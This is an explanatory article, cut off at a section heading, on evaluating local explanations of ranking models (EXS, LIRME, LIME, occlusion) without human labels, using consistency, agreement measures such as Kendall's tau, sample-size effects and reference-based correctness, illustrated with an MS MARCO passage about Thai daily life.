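# Evaluating explanations of ranking and other models without human labels: consistency, correctness and explanation length

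## What does it mean to evaluate an explanation without asking people?

An explanation method is a procedure for finding which parts of an input contributed to a machine-learning model's output. For a model that processes text, the result is usually a short list of words. The list is called an attribution if each word has an importance score, and a rationale if the method only selects words, sentences or features without scoring them. Engineers use these lists to debug models, and users can consult them when deciding how much to trust an output.

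Telling a good explanation from a bad one is hard. Researchers can test a spam filter on emails that people have already sorted, but few datasets record the right explanation for an output. Agarwal (2024) points out in *Unified Framework for Pointwise Explainable Information Retrieval* that benchmark collections for search contain no such annotations. Researchers can instead show explanations to people and collect their opinions, or observe whether the explanations help them with a task.

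Functionally grounded evaluation scores an explanation by a property that a computer can calculate, without asking people to judge it. The property might be agreement between explanations that the same method produces under different settings, or agreement with a reference list of importances that researchers take as correct. It might also be the number of words in the explanation, or the change in the model's output when those words are removed. These scores are easy to calculate, but it is much less clear how well they measure faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's own behaviour. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a widely accepted evaluation framework as arguably the field's most pressing need.

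### Ranking models and the explanation of one result

A ranking model is the part of a search engine that puts results in order. It scores how well each candidate document answers the query, then sorts the documents by score.

With older models, a specialist can trace a score by hand. BM25, a standard formula, adds up a contribution from each query word in the document. Each contribution depends on how often the word occurs in the document, how long the document is, and how many documents in the collection contain the word. Sen, Ganguly and colleagues (2020), in *The Curious Case of IR Explainability*, observe that a practitioner can compare these quantities for two documents and see why one outranks the other. A neural ranker learns its scoring from examples and has no such formula to break down by hand. In many current systems, BM25 picks a small set of candidates and a neural model re-sorts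 them.

One example is the query "what is the daily life of thai people", from MS MARCO, a large public collection of web passages. Agarwal retrieved ten passages for it with BM25 and re-sorted them with a neural ranker. The passage that BM25 had placed fifth moved to the top, with a score of 0.986. Two others scored 0.984 and 0.980, and the remaining seven scored below 0.001. The top passage is 41 words long and begins "An important thing in everyday life is SANUK", sanuk being a Thai word for fun. The rest describes how Thai people enjoy having fun in company, for instance by eating together or going out with friends.

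A local explanation accounts for one output, such as why a passage was ranked first, whereas a global explanation describes a model's behaviour in general. Agarwal applied EXS (Explainable Search), which produces local explanations of rankings, and removed common words such as "the" from its output. The terms with the largest weights were life (12.80), thai (11.54) and fun (9.95), followed by contents (5.60), thing (4.48), people (4.19), eat (2.98), 8139255 (1.22), persons (0.62) and things (0.54).

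Most of that list looks sensible, but two entries do not occur in the passage. The number 8139255 is the passage's identifier in the collection, and "contents" is probably the name of a field in the stored record. If so, the software passed the whole record, not just the text, to the ranker and to EXS. A reader would take these entries for mistakes, but whether they are depends on what the ranker received.

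### How perturb-and-fit works

EXS adapts LIME to ranked passages. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 for classifiers, which are models that assign inputs to categories. LIME needs no access to the model's internal workings. It changes the input many times, records how the output changes, and summarises the results with a model simple enough to read.

1. Make altered copies of the passage by deleting words at random. The number of copies is the sample size.
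2. Run the ranking model on the query and each copy, and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight for its closeness to the original, so that a copy missing three words counts for more than a copy missing thirty.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded scores from which words are present. This simple model is the surrogate, and it has one weight per word.
5. Sort the words by the size of their weights and show the top k. The number k is the explanation length.

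*Evaluating Local Model-Agnostic Explanations of Learning to Rank Models with Decision Paths* (Rahnama and Bütepage, 2022) gives the closeness of a copy as exp(−distance² / h), where h is a constant that the user picks. If the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one between lists of zeros and ones, distance² is the number of distinct words missing from the copy. With h = 10, a copy that lacks 4 words has a closeness of 0.67, and a copy that lacks 16 has a closeness of 0.20. The fitting step then minimises the sum, over all copies, of closeness × (surrogate's prediction − model's score)², plus a penalty on large weights in the surrogate.

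An invented example shows what the weights mean. Suppose that only "thai" and "life" matter, and that the ranker's score is 0.98 with both words present, 0.60 with "thai" alone, 0.50 with "life" alone and 0.10 with neither. If all four copies count equally and there is no penalty, the weight of "thai" is the average score with the word minus the average score without it, which is 0.79 − 0.30 = 0.49. The weight of "life", calculated the same way, is 0.39. The surrogate predicts 0.985 for the full passage, close to the ranker's 0.98.

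Now suppose that the ranker's score is 0.98 when both words are present and zero otherwise. The same calculation gives each word a weight of 0.49, and the surrogate predicts only 0.735 for the full passage. It also predicts 0.245 for a passage with one of the two words, where the ranker's score is zero. A linear surrogate cannot represent a score that requires both words. Its two weights look reasonable on a bar chart, so a user who saw only the chart would wrongly conclude that each word raises the score by itself.

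Sample size matters because the copies are a tiny fraction of the possible ones. There are 2⁴¹ ways, or about 2.2 trillion, to delete words from a 41-word passage. The passage has 31 distinct words, each with a weight to estimate. Agarwal used 100 copies, roughly three per weight. *EXS* (Singh, 2018) set the number at 2,000, which would be about 65 per weight here. With few copies per weight, a second run that deletes different words can produce a noticeably different list.

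Explanation length is set only at the end, when the user cuts the sorted list, but it determines which terms are shown. Singh's search interface lets the user choose the length. The first three terms of the Thai-life explanation, "life, thai, fun", look reasonable, but the first ten include the identifier.

### LIRME and EXS

*LIRME* (Verma and Ganguly, 2019) also adapts LIME to ranking. It follows the same steps as EXS but differs in how it makes the copies, what number the surrogate learns to predict, and what kind of surrogate it uses.

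| | LIRME | EXS |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | subsets of the document's words | random words deleted from random positions |
| What the surrogate predicts | the ranker's score | an estimated probability that the copy is relevant |
| Surrogate | linear regression with a penalty | linear support vector machine |

The method of making copies matters because words repeat. "Sanuk" occurs three times in the passage. Deletion by position often removes one occurrence and leaves two, so the copy still contains the word. The software library that Agarwal worked on, ir_explain, also offers a sampler that picks distinct terms and includes each one as many times as it originally occurred, so "sanuk" is either fully present or absent. Another sampler cuts the passage into chunks and keeps each chunk with a fixed probability, so neighbouring words tend to disappear together. A surrogate fitted to copies made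 this way has trouble separating the effects of adjacent words.

The choice of what to predict makes a larger difference. LIRME's surrogate learns the ranker's score directly. LIME expects class probabilities, however, and a ranker does not produce any, so Singh proposed three ways to turn a score into a probability of relevance:

- Top-k binary conversion gives a copy the value 1 if it scores higher than the document at a chosen position in the original ranking, and 0 if it does not.
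- Score-based conversion takes 1 minus the copy's relative shortfall from the top document's score, and gives 1 to any copy that matches or beats it.
- Rank-based conversion works out where the copy would stand in the list and gives a value that falls with its position, down to 0 for a copy that drops off the end.

If a copy of the Thai-life passage scored 0.50, score-based conversion would give it 0.50 / 0.986, or 0.51. The copy would rank fourth against the full list of ten, so rank-based conversion would give it 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. Under binary conversion, the result depends on the cut-off position. The copy would be irrelevant with the cut-off at the third document, which scored 0.980, but relevant with the cut-off at the fourth, which scored about 0.0005.

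EXS with binary labels therefore identifies the words that keep a passage above some threshold, whereas LIRME identifies the words that move its score. Singh uses this by setting the threshold at the score of document B, so that the weights for document A indicate which words put A ahead of B. EXS and LIRME can disagree about a passage without either being wrong, because a word may change the score a lot but never move it across the threshold.

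The surrogates differ too. A support vector machine fits the boundary that best separates relevant copies from irrelevant ones, and its weights have no natural unit. The 12.80 for "life" is not a share of the ranker's 0.986, and comparing it with a raw LIRME weight would make no sense. Singh's system also gives negative weights to words that favour relevance, a quirk inherited from LIME's code, whereas Agarwal's charts give such words positive weights.

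Descriptions of LIRME's regression differ. Rahnama and Bütepage describe it as lasso, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Agarwal describes the default as ridge regression, which penalises squared weights and so shrinks them all but rarely removes any. With lasso, the penalty therefore affects how many words remain in the explanation, whereas with ridge, only the user's cut-off shortens it.

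Both methods can also explain rankers that take numeric features, such as a BM25 score for the page title, instead of words that can be deleted. Rahnama and Bütepage's version of EXS replaces randomly chosen features with their average value in the dataset. Their version of LIRME divides each feature's range into quarters, draws one at random, and records only whether that quarter contains the document's own value.

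### Three levels of evaluation

Suppose a search company wants to know whether explanations from EXS are good. The tests it could run differ mainly in how closely they reproduce real use. *A Roadmap for a Rigorous Science of Interpretability* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors with diagnosis, the researcher has doctors use it to make diagnoses and checks whether they catch more errors. For the search company, that could mean giving the bar charts to the engineers who have to find faults in the ranker. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the result with how well human-written explanations help other people do the same task. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is also the most expensive.

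Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but simplifies the task so that lay participants can take part. Researchers may show participants two explanations and ask which is better. Or they may show an input with its explanation and ask participants to predict the model's output, or to say what change to the input would change the output.

Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people and instead uses a formal definition as a proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once researchers have validated the class of models or the property in question, for example through experiments with people. They say it may also suit methods that are not yet mature and cases where experiments on people would be unethical.

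To see why this condition matters, suppose a researcher reports that a new method explains results in five words where an older one needed twenty. That is evidence of a better explanation only if earlier experiments have found that people do better with five words. Work on ranking has mostly relied on the looser allowance for immature methods. Rahnama and Bütepage defend functionally grounded evaluation as a fast filter that keeps poor explanation methods from reaching costly human trials. This is sensible, but the filter is only useful if a low score indicates a poor explanation. They also note that Verma and Ganguly justified LIRME's consistency measure, which compares explanations made with different settings, by appeal to intuition.

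Another difficulty is that people can tell whether they understand an explanation and whether it helps them, but are much less able to tell whether it is true of the model. Running more human trials would not remove this difficulty.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that evaluations had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, and plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. They argue that measures of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

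The word "sanuk" shows how much the two properties can differ. In *ir_explain*, Saha, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) consider it the most important word in the passage from a user's point of view, which is hard to dispute because the whole passage is about it. LIRME ranked "sanuk" first, while EXS gave it a negative weight, implying that the passage would have scored higher without it. Most people would surely prefer LIRME's explanation.

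Agarwal then looked at how the ranker's input text is processed. The word "sanuk" isn't in the ranker's vocabulary, so the software splits it into "san" and "uk". The ranker may never have learned to associate those fragments with Thai culture or with fun. If so, the low weight from EXS could accurately show that the ranker makes no use of the word, and LIRME's more appealing list would describe what the ranker should have used.

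The evidence leans somewhat towards EXS. Agarwal also tried occlusion, which deletes every occurrence of one word at a time and records the change in score, and it too gave "sanuk" a negative value. But occlusion and EXS both delete words from the passage, so they may share errors, and Agarwal did not explain LIRME's result. Still, the case shows that a vote among readers could not have settled which method was right.

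If the ranker received the stored record with its field name and identifier, the stray entries "contents" and "8139255" were part of its input and may have affected the score. An explanation without them would look better but be less accurate. An engineer would want to see them, because they point to a fault in how the system feeds text to the ranker.

This gives functionally grounded evaluation a justification besides low cost. To test faithfulness, a researcher compares an explanation with the model, which a computer can query as often as needed. But the scores can still end up measuring plausibility instead. If a researcher builds a reference from words that seem relevant to people, the scores will reward plausible explanations, even though no person ever looks at one.

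### Two kinds of human label

The phrase "without human labels" needs a qualification because search research uses two kinds of human labels. A judgment of an explanation records what somebody thinks of a list like "life, thai, fun". Functionally grounded evaluation uses no judgments of this kind. A relevance judgment records whether a document answers a query and doesn't assess any explanation. For example, assessors gave the Thai-life passage a relevance grade of 3, which Saha and colleagues describe as highly relevant.

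Some functionally grounded measures use relevance judgments. For example, LIRME's correctness measure compares an explanation with a reference built from the words of documents that assessors judged relevant to the query. No one rates the explanation itself, but the measure works only for benchmark queries that have relevance judgments. Agarwal considers this an obvious drawback, since a search engine in daily use mostly handles queries that nobody has assessed. Occlusion avoids this drawback because it needs only the query, the document and the ranker.

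Where the labels come from also affects what a score can mean. Relevance judgments describe documents and what people need from them. The ranker may have learned to pick the same documents using other signals, in which case a reference made from relevant documents would be a poor guide to what the ranker does.

### Measuring agreement between two explanations

Many functionally grounded scores come down to comparing two lists of terms, so the choice of comparison matters. Four measures are common.

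Kendall's tau compares two orderings of the same terms. It is the number of pairs of terms that appear in the same order in both, minus the number that appear in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. For "life, thai, fun" and "thai, life, fun", two pairs are in the same order and one is reversed, so tau is 1/3. Tau is 1 for identical orderings and −1 for reversed ones.

Cosine similarity compares the weights that two explanations give to terms. It multiplies the two weights of each term, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. If one explanation gives "life" and "thai" the weights 2 and 1, and another gives them 1 and 2, the result is 4/5, or 0.8. Multiplying all the weights in one explanation by ten doesn't change the result, which helps when two surrogates use different scales.

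Top-k overlap is the share of the top k terms that two explanations have in common. The top three are "life, thai, fun" for EXS and "sanuk, life, thai" for LIRME, so the overlap is 2/3.

Rank-biased overlap also counts shared terms, but gives more weight to agreement near the top. It takes the overlap of the first terms, the first two, the first three and so on, and averages these overlaps with weights that shrink by a constant factor at each step. For EXS and LIRME the overlaps are 0, 1/2 and 2/3. With a factor of 0.9, which Saha and colleagues use for comparing document rankings, the weights are 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The weighted average is 0.37, while identical lists would get 1.

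The measures can disagree even on lists this short. Occlusion's top three terms for the passage were "thai, everyday, life". Comparing the three methods in pairs gives these values:

| Pair | Top-3 overlap | Kendall's tau (shared terms only) | Rank-biased overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXS and LIRME | 0.67 | 1 | 0.37 |
| EXS and occlusion | 0.67 | −1 | 0.37 |
| LIRME and occlusion | 0.67 | −1 | 0.20 |

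The three pairs of lists are equally close by top-3 overlap, but under tau the first pair matches perfectly and the other two are complete opposites. Tau takes these extreme values because each pair of lists shares only "life" and "thai", which leaves only one pair of terms whose order can be compared. Agarwal notes that tau is awkward to calculate when one list contains terms missing from the other. Dropping the unshared terms makes the calculation possible but discards the most interesting disagreement here, which is over "sanuk".

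Tau also ignores the size of the weights, which Agarwal illustrates with two invented explanations. Both list the same terms in the same order, so tau is 1, but one concentrates its weight on the leading terms and the other spreads it almost evenly. A user would learn different things from them. Cosine similarity reflects this difference, but it can stay high when the order changes. In the example with weights 2 and 1 against 1 and 2, cosine similarity is 0.8 while tau is −1.

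Rahnama and Bütepage found that the choice of measure can decide which method scores higher. They compared LIRME and EXS with the same reference for one document from a search benchmark with numeric features. LIRME did better on Spearman's rank correlation (0.39 to 0.30), which, like tau, depends only on order. EXS did better on Euclidean similarity (0.72 to 0.69), which depends on the weights. Both scored 0.6 on how well they picked out the reference's ten most important features. They conclude that no generally accepted measure exists and that the right one depends on how users see the explanation. They recommend Spearman's correlation where users see features in order of importance, because small changes in weight that don't change the order don't affect it.

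## Does the explanation stay the same when the sample size changes?

An engineer who runs EXS twice on the same passage can get two different lists, because each run deletes different words. Consistency is the agreement between explanations of the same output made with different settings, such as sample sizes. Verma and Ganguly proposed it as a test for explanations of rankings when they introduced LIRME. Albarelli, Lucchese and colleagues, in *On the Application of a Common Theoretical Explainability Framework in Information Retrieval*, quote their reasoning: the choice of samples around a document "should not result in considerable differences in the predicted explanation vector". (Mean Rank Correlation, which its authors also call consistency, is a different measure and tests how the model behaves.)

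### Averaging Kendall's tau over several settings

To calculate consistency, a researcher explains one query-document pair under several settings, sorts the terms of each explanation by weight, and averages Kendall's tau over all pairs of orders. Suppose a run with 100 copies gives the order a b c d e, and a run with 1,000 copies gives b a c e d. Five terms form 10 pairs, and two of these, a–b and d–e, swap places, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. If a third run with 5,000 copies gives a b c e d, it differs from each of the others in one pair, so both of those taus are 0.8. The consistency over the three settings is the average of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8, about 0.73.

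*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) uses almost the same method for images, which LIME explains by dividing them into regions and hiding some of the regions. The researcher repeats the run with new random samples but keeps the image, the classifier, the regions and all of LIME's settings fixed, so this version isolates the effect of random sampling. The researcher then averages Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs of runs. The two versions' scores aren't comparable, because Spearman's correlation and tau can give different values for the same two orders. For a b c d e and b a c e d, Spearman's correlation is 0.8 and tau is 0.6.

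Verma and Ganguly tested LIRME on TREC-8, a benchmark made up mostly of news articles, with three ways of making the altered copies. The first picks words uniformly at random, the second favours words with a high tf-idf weight (frequent in the document but rare in the collection), and the third keeps or drops whole chunks of text. According to Rahnama and Bütepage, the explanations stayed consistent when the sample size and explanation length changed, but their correctness, or agreement with a reference, was never more than 30%. The low correctness may be partly due to the reference, which was built from relevant documents.

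The result for length is less impressive than it sounds. If the software fits one surrogate and then cuts the sorted list at five or ten terms, the five shared terms have the same order in both lists, so tau over them must be 1.

According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*, the TREC-8 experiments suggest that uniform and tf-idf sampling produce stronger explanations than chunk sampling. A likely reason is that chunk sampling blurs the effects of neighbouring words. This may help explain the disagreement over "sanuk" in the Thai-life passage. Agarwal's LIRME run, which ranked the word first, used chunk sampling and may have given "sanuk" credit that belonged to neighbouring words, including "life" and "thai".

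### Why small samples reorder terms

A surrogate weight is an estimate, like a percentage in an opinion poll. In the simplest case, it is the difference between two average scores, and another random set of copies would give slightly different averages. The typical size of this random error, called the standard error, is proportional to one over the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many copies.

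Suppose the copies' scores have a standard deviation of 0.4 and half the copies contain any given word. With n copies that all count equally, the standard error of a word's weight is 2 × 0.4/√n. But LIME gives copies far from the original a low weight, so the sample carries less information. If n copies carry only as much information as n/4 equally weighted ones, the standard error is 1.6/√n, or 0.16 with 100 copies.

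Two words might have weights that would differ by 0.05 if the number of copies were unlimited. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times that of one weight. With 100 copies it is 0.23, more than four times the 0.05 difference the researcher wants to detect. The results below assume a normal distribution.

| Copies | Standard error of each weight | Chance that a run puts the two words in the wrong order | Chance that two runs disagree | Average tau for this pair |
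|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | 41% | 48% | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 24% | 37% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.016 | 1.4% | 2.7% | 0.95 |

With the 100 copies Agarwal used, the order of these two words is not much more reliable than a coin toss. With the 2,000 copies Singh set for EXS, it would still be wrong about 16% of the time.

When the gap between two words' weights is half as wide, ordering them equally reliably takes four times the sample. Two words with exactly equal weights come out in opposite orders in half of all pairs of runs, however large the sample. Tau therefore depends on the passage as well as on the method. A passage in which a few words clearly dominate will get a high consistency score, while one in which thirty words contribute about equally will get a low score, even if every weight is accurate to the second decimal place.

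Albarelli and colleagues instead suggest judging a sample by the ratio of copies to possible copies, which they call the explanatory potential of the evidence. This ratio is a poor guide to sampling error. For the 41-word Thai-life passage, it is about one in 22 billion with 100 copies and one in 220 million with 10,000. Both ratios are practically zero, yet the error rate in the example above falls from 41% to 1.4%. Sampling error depends much more on the number of copies than on their share of the possible ones, which is also why pollsters can survey a large country with a thousand interviews.

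### How many copies are enough?

Each extra copy requires one more run of the model. Explaining ten search results with 2,000 copies each takes 20,000 runs of the ranker, compared with ten to rank them. *BayLIME* (2020) points out that LIME spends most of its time running the model. The best way to speed it up is therefore to run the model on fewer copies, but this makes its explanations less consistent.

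One practical approach is to increase the sample size until the explanation stops changing. Akhavan Rahnama, Bütepage and Boström, in *Local Point-Wise Explanations of LambdaMART*, did this for LambdaMART, a ranker that combines many decision trees and takes numeric features. They explained the results of more than 100 queries from each of three benchmarks, MQ2008, Web10K and Yahoo. The methods were LIRME, three versions of EXS, ordinary LIME, and SHAP, which also fits a surrogate to altered copies but weights the copies differently. At each sample size up to 5,000, they took the half of the features with the largest weights and compared it with the top half at the previous sample size. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either.

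The similarity rose and then levelled off for several methods. The exceptions were the rank-based version of EXS on MQ2008, and LIME, SHAP and the binary version of EXS on Yahoo. SHAP was the most consistent method on MQ2008 and Web10K, and LIME was the most consistent on Yahoo. The researchers chose 3,000 copies for MQ2008, 4,000 for Web10K and 5,000 for Yahoo, and used the same number for every method to make the comparison fair.

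MQ2008 has 46 features, so the top half has 23, and two random sets of 23 would have a Jaccard similarity of about a third. At a similarity of 0.8, the two sets share 20 or 21 features. No method reached 1, which means that features near the cut-off were still moving in and out of the top half when the curves flattened. If the software extends the earlier sample instead of drawing a new one, 4,000 of the 5,000 copies in the last step are the same as before, and the two explanations will agree partly because they share those copies.

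The same problem is more obvious when users fix the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends doing this, or choosing the samples by a deterministic rule, so that LIME gives the same explanation every time. This helps an auditor reproduce a result, but it makes repeated runs perfectly consistent without making any weight more accurate, since the software only repeats one random draw. *Explainability Fact Sheets* also sets a higher standard, that explanations should ideally be almost indistinguishable whichever sample the software draws.

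Other researchers measure the instability directly. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes running LIME many times on a single input, recording the top few features each time, and calculating how often each feature appears. A feature that appears in only half of the runs is there partly by chance. In *Statistical Stability Indices for LIME* (2020), Visani and colleagues proposed two scores for repeated runs. The Variables Stability Index measures how consistently the runs select the same features. The Coefficients Stability Index measures how often the confidence intervals for a feature's weight overlap between runs. An explanation can score well on the first index and badly on the second if LIME keeps choosing the same features but gives them very different weights.

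Two methods from 2021 build such checks into the explanation. S-LIME, by Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang, runs a statistical test before selecting each feature. If the leading candidate is not clearly ahead of the next one, it draws more copies and tests again. BayesLIME, by Dylan Slack and colleagues, attaches an interval to every weight and estimates how many more copies would narrow the interval to a width the user chooses. In the two-word example with 100 copies, the intervals would show that the order of the words is unknown, which a bar chart of the weights alone would not show.

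BayLIME, a separate method despite the similar name, lets the user supply prior knowledge about the weights. Each resulting weight is a compromise between the prior value and the estimate from the samples. A strong prior makes repeated runs agree because they all start from the same assumption, but it makes the explanation more accurate only if that assumption is right.

### Equal orders with different weights

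Because tau ignores the size of the weights, Agarwal's thesis at the Indian Statistical Institute proposes a score-based dissimilarity to use alongside it. The new measure adds up the absolute differences between the two weights of each shared term, then divides the sum by r, the number of shared terms m over the number of distinct terms N in the two lists together:

D = (1/r) × Σ |e₁ᵢ − e₂ᵢ|, where r = m/N

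D is 0 for identical explanations, and larger values mean greater disagreement. Suppose one explanation gives five terms the weights 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.06 and 0.04, and another gives the same terms 0.22, 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18. Both put the terms in the same order, so tau is 1. All five terms are shared, so r is also 1, and D is 0.18 + 0.09 + 0 + 0.13 + 0.14 = 0.54.

Dividing by r is meant to penalise lists with few terms in common, but the penalty is weak. The formula equals N times the average difference over the shared terms. For two lists of ten terms, N is 10 if they share everything and 19 if they share a single term, so the overlap changes the result by less than a factor of two. If the single shared term has the same weight in both lists, D is 0, the score for a perfect match, even though the other 18 terms each appear in only one list. When the lists share nothing, D is undefined.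 For these reasons, the overlap is worth reporting separately.

Agarwal applied both measures to EXS and occlusion, using the top five documents for each of ten benchmark queries. In the thesis, Agarwal calls this a consistency experiment, but it compares two methods rather than one method under different settings. For each document, Agarwal took the top ten EXS terms and reranked them by occlusion. The average tau was 0.16, so the methods ordered about 58% of term pairs the same way.

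For the query "right pelvic pain causes", two documents both had a tau of 0.07, but their dissimilarities were 0.30 and 0.51. The two methods spread their weight over the terms in a similar way for the first document but not for the second. For another query, one document had a tau of 0.69, the highest of the 15 results that Agarwal lists, but its dissimilarity of 0.51 was the joint worst.

*BayLIME* raises the same objection to Kendall's W, a measure of agreement among several rankings that runs from 0 to 1. The paper instead measures how much each feature's rank varies between runs, giving more weight to important features. Swaps among words that hardly matter therefore have little effect, whereas Kendall's tau counts a swap at the bottom of the list as heavily as one at the top.

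### Small edits to the input

Robustness is agreement between explanations of two nearly identical inputs. Unlike a test of consistency, a test of robustness changes the input and keeps the settings the same. Saha and colleagues tried this on the Thai-life passage with three trivial edits, changing "represent" to "represents" and "several" to "multiple", and adding "most" before "Thai people" in the last sentence. EXS displays the five terms with the strongest positive influence and the five with the strongest negative influence. Only three of the ten were the same before and after the edits: "represent" (or "represents"), "sanuk" and "important", which changed from positive to negative. Agarwal, describing the same edits, reports that "thai", the second-ranked positive term for the original passage, also became negative.

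These are large changes for a passage whose meaning stayed the same. But neither publication reports explaining the original passage more than once, so the edits may not be the cause. Agarwal's run used only 100 copies, few enough that many terms could change order without any edit.

The two publications report different terms even for the passage before the edits. Saha and colleagues list "important" among its five strongest positive terms, but it is not among the ten highest-weighted terms in Agarwal's run. Agarwal also reports that "life" was the strongest positive term both before and after the edits, but it is not among the three shared terms that Saha and colleagues report. Different settings, such as different lists of excluded common words, could explain these differences, but sampling noise is at least as likely.

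A better test would be to explain the original passage and the edited one ten times each, with new random samples every time. Suppose an explanation of the original shares three terms on average with an explanation of the edited passage. If two explanations of the original share eight on average, the edits changed the explanation. If they also share only about three, the experiment has measured consistency, not robustness.

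The test should also record the ranker's score for the edited passage, which neither publication gives. Robustness is desirable if the ranker scores the two passages similarly, but neural rankers' scores sometimes change a lot after small changes in wording. If that happened here, a faithful explanation would have to change too, and a method that gave the same list for both passages would hide the ranker's instability.

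### What a larger sample cannot correct

As the number of copies grows, the surrogate's weights settle on fixed values. Those values depend on the ranker and on how the software makes the copies, how it weights them and what kind of surrogate it fits, so they can still describe the ranker poorly however many copies are used.

Suppose a ranker gives a passage 0.4 points for containing "fun" and another 0.6 for containing both "thai" and "life". A researcher fits a linear surrogate without a penalty to an unlimited number of copies of the passage, in which every combination of the three words is equally common. If all copies count equally, "fun" gets a weight of 0.40. "Thai" and "life" get 0.30 each, because each word adds 0.6 in the half of the copies that contain the other and nothing in the rest.

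Now suppose the researcher weights the copies by closeness, with h = 0.5, so that a copy missing one word counts 0.14 times as much as a complete one. Copies that contain "life" now make up 88% of the total weight, and "thai" and "life" both rise to 0.53, while "fun" stays at 0.40. The word that was most important is now one of the least important, even though the ranker hasn't changed and there is no sampling noise. Repeated runs with the same h would give identical explanations, but the two choices of h give different ones.

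Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg derived these limits mathematically in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020). They proved that for a linear model, LIME's weights converge to values proportional to the model's coefficients, so LIME finds the features that matter. They also showed that poorly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features. Real rankers are not linear, so approximating them with a linear model usually adds further error.

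*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) measured the two kinds of error separately for linear explanations with five coefficients as the sample grew, averaging over ten inputs from each benchmark. The estimation error, which comes from using a finite sample, nearly disappeared beyond a certain sample size. The approximation error remained, because five coefficients cannot reproduce the model however many copies the researcher adds. On Adult, a standard dataset about people's incomes, about 1,000 copies were enough in practice. The paper's theorem guarantees the result only with about 10¹¹ copies, so such a worst-case guarantee is little help in choosing a sample size.

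Albarelli and colleagues nevertheless write that higher consistency means a more faithful explanation. They argue that inconsistent explanations indicate that the ranker's behaviour near the document is hard to approximate. This is partly right, because when a linear surrogate fits badly, the leftover differences add to the noise and lower consistency at a given sample size. But a larger sample or a fixed seed raises consistency without improving the fit. Consistency also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a method that returned the same list for every passage would be perfectly consistent.

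Low consistency is much better evidence of errors than high consistency is of correctness. If there is one correct order of the terms and two runs order a pair differently, one of the runs must be wrong. Two runs with a tau of 0.6 over five terms order two pairs differently, so they contain at least two errors between them. A tau of 1 doesn't limit the number of errors, because both runs may contain the same ones.

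In the LambdaMART experiments, explanation methods still disagreed when samples were large. Using samples of 3,000 to 5,000, Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues calculated the average Kendall's tau between different methods' explanations of the same documents. Among the methods that fit surrogates, it ranged from 0.4 to 0.8 on MQ2008, from 0.3 to 0.5 on Web10K, and from 0.4 to 0.5 on Yahoo. Part of the disagreement is leftover noise, and part arises because EXS and LIRME explain different quantities. But LIRME and ordinary LIME both predict the ranker's score with a linear regression and differ mainly in how they make the copies. Their agreement was still only 0.6 on MQ2008 and 0.5 on the other two datasets, and neither method's consistency can show which of them is closer to what the ranker does.

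## Does the explanation agree with a reference, and where can one come from?

To choose between two stable but different explanations, a researcher can measure their correctness, meaning their agreement with a reference. Agreement is easy to calculate, for example with cosine similarity or a rank correlation, but a reliable reference is much harder to find. Researchers have derived references from relevant documents, the internal structure of simple models, rules they wrote themselves, and the change in a ranker's score when they delete a word.

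### Words from relevant documents

To build LIRME's reference, Verma and Ganguly gave a weight to every word in the documents that assessors had judged relevant to the query. An explanation is correct in this sense if it gives high weights to words prominent in those documents.

Accounts of the weights differ. Rahnama and Bütepage describe them as term frequencies (simple counts). Agarwal and the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* describe them as scores from a language model with Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, which combines a word's share of the document with its share of the whole collection. When used for ranking, such a model gives more weight to words that are frequent in the document and rare elsewhere. The second account is probably right, since Agarwal worked on software that implements the measure and remarks that Verma and Ganguly do not say why they chose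 this score.

Agarwal calculated the reference for the Thai-life query from ten relevant passages. The word "thai" had the largest weight, 0.73, followed by "songkran" (0.35), "thailand" (0.34) and "chiang" (0.21). The next six were "languag", "à", "siames", "april", "festiv" and "isan", with weights between 0.17 and 0.11. The software cuts words down to their stems. LIRME's explanation of the top passage had a cosine similarity of 0.25 with this reference.

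The reference made a good result almost impossible. Songkran is the Thai New Year, and the passage that LIRME explained does not mention it. Only one of the ten terms, "thai", occurs in the passage, and a LIRME explanation can only give weight to words that occur there. If the reference consisted of these ten terms alone, the highest possible cosine similarity would be 0.76, and an explanation would have to list only "thai" to reach it. Adding "life" or "fun" would lower the score, even if the ranker relied on them heavily.

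The software averages each word's score over only the passages that contain it, which probably makes this worse. A word that occurs in one passage out of ten keeps its full score from that passage, so a single text about the New Year could have put "songkran", "april" and "festiv" on the list. The 30% limit on LIRME's correctness in the TREC-8 experiments may have a similar cause, in which case it is due more to the reference than to LIRME.

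Rahnama and Bütepage have a more basic objection to the reference. They argue that nobody has an objective way to tell whether a ranker learned term frequencies from its training data, or how much weight it gives them. They add that developers rarely train rankers on raw counts and instead use features calculated from them, such as BM25 scores. The second objection is weaker if the weights came from a smoothed language model, because benchmark datasets include such scores among their features, but this doesn't affect the first.

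The reference depends on the query and the relevant documents but not on the ranker, so it stays the same when the search company replaces its ranker. Suppose a faulty ranker scored passages purely by length. An accurate explanation would give every word about the same weight and get a low correctness score, while a false explanation that listed "thai" and "thailand" would get a high one.

### The path through a decision tree

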